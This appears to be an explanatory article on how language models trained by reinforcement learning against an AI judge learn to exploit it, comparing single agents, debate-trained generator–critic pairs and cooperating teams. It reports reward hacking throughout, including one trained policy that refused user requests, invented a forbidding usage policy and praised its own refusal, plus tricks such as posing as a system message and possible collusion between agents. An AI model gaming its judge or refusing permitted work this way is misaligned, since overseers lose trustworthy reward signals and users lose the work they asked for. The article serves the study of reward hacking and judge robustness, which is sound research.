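# How AI agents trained together learn to exploit an automated judge

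## What changes when several agents are trained against one judge

Developers now train many language models partly on scores from another language model, called the judge. The model being trained answers a task, the judge scores the answer, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. Developers use it mostly where no program can check an answer, as with essays, advice or research plans. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), training in areas that are hard to check relies substantially on ratings by language models, labels from human experts, or both.

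*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that some judges often accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as the correct answer to a maths problem. A model that happens to write one of these during training is rewarded, and over many repetitions it can learn to write little else. Judge hacking here means learning outputs that win approval because of the judge's errors rather than the outputs' quality. The mechanism is fairly simple with one model and one judge, but it is more complicated when several agents learn from the same judge, because one agent's text can expose another's trick or help it work.

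Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained models at Google DeepMind with one agent and with several. In the one-agent version, the policy (the model in training) receives a competition-style maths question, reasons in private and writes a solution. The judge, a smaller and weaker model, sees the question and the solution but not the private reasoning, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. Training changes the policy but not the judge.

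The two-agent version adds a critic. The agent that proposes the solution is now called the generator, and the critic reads that solution and argues against it. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique before it votes. If the generator earns 0.75, the critic earns 0.25. One policy plays both roles under different prompts, which is called self-play, and the whole procedure is called debate training.

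Adding the critic changed two things that affect whether judge hacking gets easier. The judging context, all the text the judge reads before its verdict, now includes words from an agent that benefits from the opposite verdict. There is also now a rule for dividing reward between agents, where before there was only a score.

### From a score to a change in the model

Training algorithms mostly work by comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give a typical recipe. The policy makes eight attempts, or rollouts, at each prompt, and the judge gives each one a score from 0 to 9. (To get a finer signal they use the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.) The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, then computes an advantage for every rollout:

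$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is greater when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for accepting a rollout and 0 for rejecting it. On a hard problem, it accepts one rollout in a group of eight. The group mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the accepted rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy problem, it accepts six of eight, and each accepted rollout gets an advantage of only about 0.5. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A worthless output that the judge wrongly accepts on a hard problem can therefore get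 a large advantage, because it may be the only rewarded rollout in its group.

The formula does not take into account the reason for a score. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

Not every judge error is dangerous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the output's true quality, a bias and random noise. Bias and noise behave very differently under training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on something else about them, such as a keyword.

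If a judge randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that an error-free judge would give, but right answers still earn more. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the errors add to every rollout alike, so the policy mostly just learns more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for random errors in general, as long as the two error rates add up to less than one.

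If a judge accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, rollouts with the phrase beat rollouts without it in group after group, and training can lead the policy to write the phrase more often. The judge's error rate then rises during training even though the judge has not changed. Taking more votes from the same judge helps little, because averaging eight votes reduces the noise but not the bias. Such an error may also carry over between questions more readily than real skill does. Kenton and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for one of their results, reasoning that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

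With two players, comparisons need some care because a critique and a solution are different kinds of text. In the DeepMind set-up, training picks one turn at random, holds everything before it fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. For example, several critiques of the same solution each get a reward, and only the text of that turn contributes to the update.

### Who gains when the judge errs

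An agent trained alone benefits from a judge's error only when the error is a false acceptance. A false rejection gives it no benefit, and the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers one. With several agents, which agent benefits from which error depends on the reward rule.

In debate training, the agents are opponents. The generator earns the judge's vote share, $r$, and the critic earns $1 - r$. If a trick moves the vote share to $r + d$, the generator gains $d$ and the critic loses $d$. The rewards are constant-sum because they always total 1, so no trick, by either player or by both together, can raise both. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward would make them zero-sum without changing any incentive.

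The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two agents with a human judge. Their hope rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a generator that relies on a false argument is easy for its opponent to beat, and the critic has a reason to show the judge the flaw that the judge would have missed. They note that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

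When the generator's and critic's rewards add up to a constant, they cannot both gain at once. The generator can still benefit from false acceptances, though, and the critic now benefits from false rejections, which previously rewarded neither agent. A critic that persuades the judge to reject a correct answer is also hacking the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that a win-or-lose verdict gives a player who is behind reason to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge, and that graded scores might reduce this.

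The guarantee also covers only the reward that the players actually split. Several ordinary design choices break it:

- Penalties outside the sum. In the DeepMind runs a critique over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a turn without validly formatted reasoning gets −1 in place of its whole reward. If a critic due 0.25 pays a penalty of 0.10, the two players together earn 0.90. Both can then raise the total by keeping to the format. That is harmless, and intended, but the total is no longer fixed.
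- Draws. A draw worth 0.5 to each side keeps the sum at 1. A draw worth 0.6 does not: evenly matched players expect 0.5 each from a contested verdict, so both do better if the critic lets the matter rest. (Kenton's team tried permitting draws in preliminary runs, without benefit.)
- A shared side goal. It seems natural to pay both agents a bonus when both are honest. Irving and colleagues warn against this, because the judge has no independent definition of honesty to apply, and the agents could earn the bonus with statements that agree with each other and are both false. They also mention a cruder route, in which an agent hacks the software that runs the debate so that both players win every time.

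Keeping the sum of the players' rewards constant gives weaker protection with three or more players than with two, because two of them can gain together at the expense of the others.

Agents that work as a team can share a reward. Suppose one agent drafts a report, another checks it and a third edits it, and all three receive the judge's score for the final text. If the judge accepts a flawed report (a false acceptance), all three benefit. Pointing out a flaw the judge would have missed therefore lowers the checker's own reward, whereas it would raise the reward of a critic in a debate. If the judge rejects a good report (a false rejection), all three lose reward, so no agent has a reason to cause one.

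It is also hard to tell from a shared score which agent earned it. If the editor adds a phrase that fools the judge, the algorithm reinforces the draft and the checker's notes as well as the phrase. Dividing a team's score among its members is called credit assignment, and it is easy in some tasks. In the test environments of *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among cooperating agents, the joint reward is built from the individual agents' rewards and can be separated back into them. A judge's single verdict on a finished report has no such parts, so the developer has to add a rule for dividing the credit or give every agent the same score.

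In pairwise judging, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, instead of scoring each alone (pointwise judging). Kenton's team tried a version in which the judge compares two solutions to the same question, and the chosen one earns 1 and the other 0. As in debate, the rewards add up to a constant, so when the judge picks the wrong solution, its author gains at the other's expense. Unlike in debate, neither author can respond to the other.

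When two rival agents have both learned the same trick, each still wins about half the time because the judge must choose one. Neither can drop the trick without losing to the other, even though the quality of both outputs may have fallen a long way. Because their rewards add up to a constant, the agents cannot profit jointly, but this does not by itself protect the developer. The average reward stays at one half, so the developer cannot detect a drop in quality from it.

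Rollouts within a GRPO group compete in a weaker sense, because each one's advantage depends on the others' scores. But under pointwise judging, the judge scores each rollout separately, so the text of one can't affect the score of another. Pointwise judging is appealing partly because eight rollouts need only eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts.

### How often an exploit turns up

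Training can only reinforce what the policy actually writes, so an exploit that never appears in a rollout never spreads, even if the judge would reward it. For a single agent, Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it and by the number of responses in a training step. In their runs, an exploit took hold after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of it, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

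A hypothetical example shows how extra agents change this arithmetic. Suppose each agent has a 0.01 probability of producing a certain exploit in each episode, independently of the others, and the exploit always fools the judge.

Training several agents instead of one can make an exploit more common or less common, depending on how many agents it requires. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of producing its part of the exploit in an episode. If any one agent can produce the whole exploit, a team of three does so with probability $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%, which is three times the rate for a single agent. If two particular agents must each produce half in the same episode, the probability is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, which is a hundredth of the single-agent rate.

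Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per training step in their experiments, and their lower threshold was 234 rewarded examples. With 256 episodes per step and the same threshold, the lone agent would need about 90 steps at its starting rate, the team of three about 30, and the pair that must act jointly about 9,000, although the actual runs lasted 300. Using the starting rate makes these estimates too high, since the rate climbs once reinforcement begins. The threshold also comes from single-agent training and may not apply to several agents. The ordering should hold despite both problems.

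The threefold gain comes from three agents making three attempts, and a lone agent with three attempts would find the exploit just as often. A fair comparison between one agent and several has to hold the number of attempts equal, or at least report it. What each agent learns from an exploit also depends on whether the agents share weights. If the three agents are copies of one policy, a single lucky find updates all of them. If they have separate weights, only the agent that wrote the exploit learns to write it, while a shared reward reinforces whatever its teammates happened to be doing.

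The hundredfold loss is fragile for a different reason, because it depends on the agents acting independently. Two copies of one policy tend to write similar things. If the second copy produces its part of the exploit in 50% of the cases where the first does, the joint probability is 0.5%, fifty times the independent figure. An agent that reads its partner's text before writing can raise that probability further. And if one part of the exploit already raises the score a little, training can reinforce the parts one after the other, so they don't have to appear together by chance first.

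An opponent can lower the chance that the judge accepts an exploit. Suppose the generator produces a particular exploit in 1% of rollouts and the judge alone accepts it 90% of the time. A critic that points it out might reduce acceptance to 30%. The exploit would then be rewarded in 0.3% of rollouts instead of 0.9%, and should take about three times as long to establish itself, perhaps longer than the training run. But the critic's own text can also exploit the judge. Each of the critic's tricks has some chance of appearing and some chance of working, and these tricks are not necessarily rarer than the ones the critic suppresses.

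Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability, which is how quickly a policy finds a weakness, from exploitability, which is how quickly the behaviour spreads afterwards. The arithmetic above mostly concerns discoverability.

### Exploits, shared habits and collusion

If two agents trained against the same judge both end up opening every answer with the same empty phrase, and the judge keeps approving, they usually aren't colluding.

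The phrase is an exploit because of how the judge responds to it. An agent can exploit a judge alone, and two agents can exploit the same judge in unrelated ways.

Both agents' use of the phrase is a shared habit, meaning that each would keep using the phrase whatever the other did. This needs no coordination. In self-play, the same weights produce both players' text, so a phrase learned in one role may well appear in the other. Agents with separate weights can also learn the same phrase because the same judge rewards it in both.

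Tacit collusion is a stronger claim. It means restraint or coordination that benefits the agents jointly, arises without any agreement, and persists because the others punish an agent that deviates. In the earlier example, a draw is worth 0.6 to each side. Suppose the same two players meet many times and have some memory of earlier rounds. They are colluding in this sense if each lets the draw stand and responds to an attack by attacking in the rounds that follow. Researchers test for tacit collusion by forcing one agent to deviate and watching how the others react. A debate that ends after one critique and one verdict has no later round in which to punish deviation.

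By this definition, teammates who fool a judge together are generally not colluding either. Under a shared reward an agent that exposes the team's exploit cuts its own pay, so no threat from the others is needed to keep it quiet. The reward rule does all the work, and the remedy is to change the rule. (Irving and colleagues use "collude" more loosely, for agents that tell matching lies because a joint bonus pays them to.)

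Transcripts alone may not show which of these has happened, because agents can discuss a scheme and never carry it out, or coordinate without mentioning it. *Colosseum* therefore checks what agents do as well as what they write. A language model rates their messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and these ratings are not used as rewards. A separate measure tracks how far the agents' actions fall short of the best joint outcome. *Colosseum* also distinguishes agents prompted to favour their own coalition from agents given no such prompt. This distinction matters here because we can learn little about whether training produces collusion from agents that were told to collude.

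The question for each experiment is whether several agents found it easier or harder to fool the judge than one agent did, and under which reward rule.

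## The point of comparison: one agent trained alone against a judge

A single agent can learn to fool a judge within a few hundred training steps, but it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in a judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against it. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, taking between 68 and 478 steps.

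*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case from 16 training runs done for another purpose. Twelve of the runs took at least part of their reward from a GPT-4o judge that could see the reference answer, and one of those twelve policies began to exploit the judge after about 400 steps. At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of that policy's answers correct on factual questions outside the training data, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers in a similar way without changing their content, most of their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. So the judge's weakness was general, though only one of the twelve policies learned to exploit it.

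Kenton and colleagues report that the one-agent baseline in the DeepMind debate experiments also hacked its judge quickly. But some single agents never find an exploit, so one run in which several agents don't exploit the judge is weak evidence that the extra agents helped.

### Stronger judges

Liu and colleagues tested how much a better judge helps. They used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct. They then used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges give a score immediately. Others write out their reasoning first, which they learned to do partly by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Finally, they trained three policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the policies'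 responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The policies trained on non-reasoning judges learned to hack them. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed this, but policies hacked even the largest. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent the hacking, nor did penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

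With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from the gold-standard judge also rose, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then fast. But when Liu's team read the outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Across the 100 outputs they inspected, it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. The judge's prompt already contained rules against adversarial answers, and adding rules against this strategy did not stop gpt-oss-120b from accepting it.

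The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on its "hard prompts". The other two policies, both Qwen models, did not score as high. A policy trained on a judge that compares pairs of outputs also fooled GPT-4.1.

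The judges' accuracy before training predicted little of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it in a way the gold-standard judge could detect, while those trained against the reasoning judge learned to fool the gold-standard judge itself. The reasoning judges may have picked up the gold-standard judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Consistent with this, policies trained against reasoning judges that had skipped the imitation stage hacked in the ordinary way. Imitation doesn't explain why the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, though, so many judges probably share some of the weakness.

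Training directly against a strong judge can go better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions, with a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly awarded credits that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

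This is the same gpt-oss-120b that the Llama policy fooled. Scoring separate criteria may leave less room for a made-up usage policy than giving one overall score, or the model being trained may not have found anything as effective. A strong judge also can't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues had frontier models compare answers without the list, the frontier models rated the original model's answers higher than those of the model trained with the strong judge.

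A policy or group of policies that has learned to fool judges can therefore still score well with a stronger judge. Tasks with known answers allow a better test of this.

### An audit with known answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with one numerical answer each. A "hidden anchor" compares every final answer with the known correct answer. The judge has no access to the result and training never uses it, so it can show when the judge approves wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

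In the main experiment, a single model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each question and then judged them without a reference answer. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. DPO learns from pairs of answers, whereas GRPO uses group averages. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning before it answered.

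Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Since one model both wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training on a subset of the questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers were also shorter on average, which rules out padding. When a control experiment rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

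A short calculation shows how large this gap can get. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is its false-positive rate. Then:

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1 - a)f - a(1 - t) \leq 1 - a$$

The judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong, so at an accuracy of 0.20 the gap can be at most 0.80. Zhou measured 0.74. When Zhou let the models reason first, their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The headline figure therefore comes from a condition where low accuracy allowed a large gap. But a capable policy also gets many answers wrong on problems near the limit of its ability, so the gap could be similarly large there.

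Even in this setting, the agent did not always learn to exploit the judge. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a different model, Gemma-3-12B. The judge's pass rate rose sharply in three runs, without any gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

Adding more judges helped little. Zhou formed a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepts an answer only if all three do. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% after. The average after training was 65% across the three runs. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel in the mildest run would have accepted about 47%. Its strictest member alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers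 rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also became easier to fool.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next tried to fix the judge. When told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

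Both figures come from a subset of 128 questions, so 1.2% is only about one wrong answer. But Zhou got almost the same rate on all 1,319 questions with a stricter version, in which the judge solves each problem before seeing the policy's answer. The judge in that version also accepted 97% of the correct answers.

This works because it removes the policy's influence on the verdict. An ordinary judge checks whether an answer seems right, so a policy can gain by making wrong answers seem right. If the judge has to solve the problem independently, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate then can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. In practice it was well below 7%, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and the judge and the policy seldom make the same mistake.

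The 7% ceiling also explains why the simpler instruction failed. A judge that really solved the problems itself could not have accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The answer on the page must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution, an effect known as anchoring.

Zhou also used the stricter version as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so the new reward prevented the hacking without making the policy better at maths.

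The method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by letting a judge choose among 16 attempts and measuring the gap between its approval and the results of hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays, advice and research plans.

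### Which exploit a policy learns

Most judges have several weaknesses, and a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to which ones matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and inverted all the scores in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With 20% of the groups inverted, the model's final score was within one percentage point of a clean run. With 30% inverted, it was within about two, though given the uncertainty, the true losses could be larger. Inverting a group's scores reverses all its advantages, so at 30% the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones, and on average 40% of the correct signal remains.

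Errors that a policy can trigger are different. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker but fell to 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

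Lyu and colleagues tried to predict before training which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They expected it to be the one with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded examples per training step. To calculate exposure, they showed seven judges 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 maths problems and recorded how often each judge accepted each kind. They also sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy to measure how often it wrote each kind, which they call its propensity.

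Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 in 174,760 responses). They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Without this design, a Latin square, the most common patterns might also have been the most effective, and it would have been hard to tell which property mattered.

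The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of those 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two.

For a more direct test, Lyu's team planted just two patterns at a time and chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. These are the figures for two of the six runs, both with the same judge:

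| Run | Planted pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure (rewarded examples per step) | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims authority for the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Says the answer is correct, without working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Says the answer is correct, without working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Poses as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

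In the first run, the less effective pattern won because the policy wrote it much more often. In the second, the less common pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. Before training, Lyu's team recorded predictions of which pattern would win and the range of steps in which it would take hold, and both predictions were correct in all six runs.

In four other runs, a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure predicted which pattern would win in three of these runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that had won before delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

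Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict everything that happens later. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often became established after the first and sometimes replaced it. The theory also explains little about exploits that nobody has listed in advance. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but Liu's policies needed 700 or more before their scores rose sharply. Larger policies trained for longer may find exploits that an audit of known patterns would miss.

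### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the exploitation in Lyu's main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. None happened on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges weren't more lenient on hard problems, since early in training they accepted the worthless patterns equally often on both. The difference comes from GRPO, which gives an accepted rollout a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight rollouts, the advantage of each accepted one is:

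$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1 - q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so each successful exploit on a hard problem changed the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem.

Failed attempts also affect training, because they get negative advantages. Over many attempts, an exploit becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. If an exploit works half the time, training reinforces it on hard problems, where the average acceptance rate is 20%, and makes it less common on easy problems, where the average is 64%. This is awkward for developers, who most want a policy to learn from the hard problems.

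### What a second agent could change

Exposure has two factors, and a second agent could change either of them.

The first is how often the policy tries an exploit. In two of Wang's runs, the policy probably didn't try one often enough to learn it, but another agent's text might prompt a policy to write something it would otherwise rarely write.

The second is how often the exploit succeeds. A critic that points out a wrong step may get the judge to work through the problem, which would help in some of the same ways as making it answer first. But the critique can also anchor the judge. And if the critic has the same blind spots as the judge, as the members of Zhou's panel partly did, it may miss the errors that matter. A teammate that vouches for a bad answer could make the exploit succeed more often.

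If a critic's objections also make the judge reject many good answers, the acceptance rate on easy problems falls toward the rate on hard ones, and any exploit that still works earns a larger advantage. To protect the judge, a critic has to lower the success rate of exploits by more than it lowers that of good answers.

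## An opponent that protects the judge: Google DeepMind's debate training on mathematics

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought of any of these points can still follow the debate, because the judge has to decide on only one short claim at each step.

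The argument can be written as two formulas. With one agent, training looks for a text $x$ about a question $q$ that the judge $H$ accepts:

$$\exists x:\ H(q, x) = 1$$

Any accepted text will do, so an exploit is as good as a correct solution. With a critic that replies with a text $y$, the generator needs something stronger:

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

The judge now reads the best reply the critic can find before deciding whether to accept $x$, so an exploit that one sentence can expose no longer works.

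Irving and colleagues use these formulas to compare debate with classes of problems. If the judge can run any fast (polynomial-time) computation, a single perfect agent can answer questions in NP, the class whose answers are easy to check. Two perfect agents in a long enough debate can answer any question in PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be much larger. They offer this only as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly.

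A correct solution also has to hold up against every reply the critic could make, and some of those replies may fool the judge into rejecting it. DeepMind's critic always earns more when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to argue against the truth.

In one small experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When two agents took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. But the agents couldn't falsify a pixel, which makes lying much harder than it is in text. They also searched for good moves with full access to the judge instead of being trained. The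 honest agent did slightly better moving second (90.4%) than first (87.4%), and a similar advantage for the second player mattered a lot in DeepMind's runs.

### Training language models to debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested debate training on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one, over two rounds of speeches. The debaters were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models trained with DPO, and their reward was the judge's confidence in their side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

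For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant" to persuade the same judge without an opponent. Half the time, it had to argue for the wrong answer.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training had no clear effect on accuracy, although the consultant persuaded the judge in about half of cases, up from 36%. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before this training, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, a drop that was barely significant. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its verdicts on how persuasive each debater was had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in their training.

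The experiment gives less support to the idea that the benefit comes from refutation. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 68% with a single consultant. It was right 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and replies added two points at most. Verdicts were equally accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply.

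Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right verdict on answers they had assigned. They did not test whether debate training makes a model better at answering questions, which is mostly what a developer wants from it.

### The DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues tested this with a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that stayed frozen throughout. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They trained on half of the problems and validated on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises its training.

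The critic could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words of visible text, depending on the run, but its private reasoning had no such limit. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they would discard the critic at deployment and keep only the generator's first answer, so they don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a highly motivated attorney who argues one side whatever the truth is.

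To detect hacking, they compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers, which training in the lone-agent and debate runs never used. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. As before, let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If it accepts a share $p$ of all solutions, then:

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1 - a)}{p(1 - p)}}$$

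It equals 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Some invented figures show why this is more useful than the judge's plain accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct:

| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hacked | 63 | 6 | 87% | 0.69 |
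| Hacked by the generator | 68 | 27 | 71% | 0.15 |
| Hacked by the critic | 7 | 1 | 36% | 0.11 |

In the second row, 71% of verdicts are right, barely above the 70% a judge would score by accepting everything. MCC falls sharply in both the second and third rows, so it can detect hacking by either player. Kenton's team count a falling MCC during training as judge hacking.

With the lone agent, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then declined. In debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps instead of falling. A third version, in which a lone agent's reward depended on the true answer instead of a judge, gave an approximate upper limit. These are the peaks on the validation problems:

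| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, judge's votes | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate, judge's votes | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| One agent, true answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues describe the gain from debate as a share of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on true answers:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

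The 45% is uncertain because the upper limit used to calculate it comes from one run. If the 95% interval for that run is symmetrical, it extends from about 75.9% to 78.8%. As the upper limit rises across that range, the share recovered falls from about 66% to 34%, even with the other two figures held fixed.

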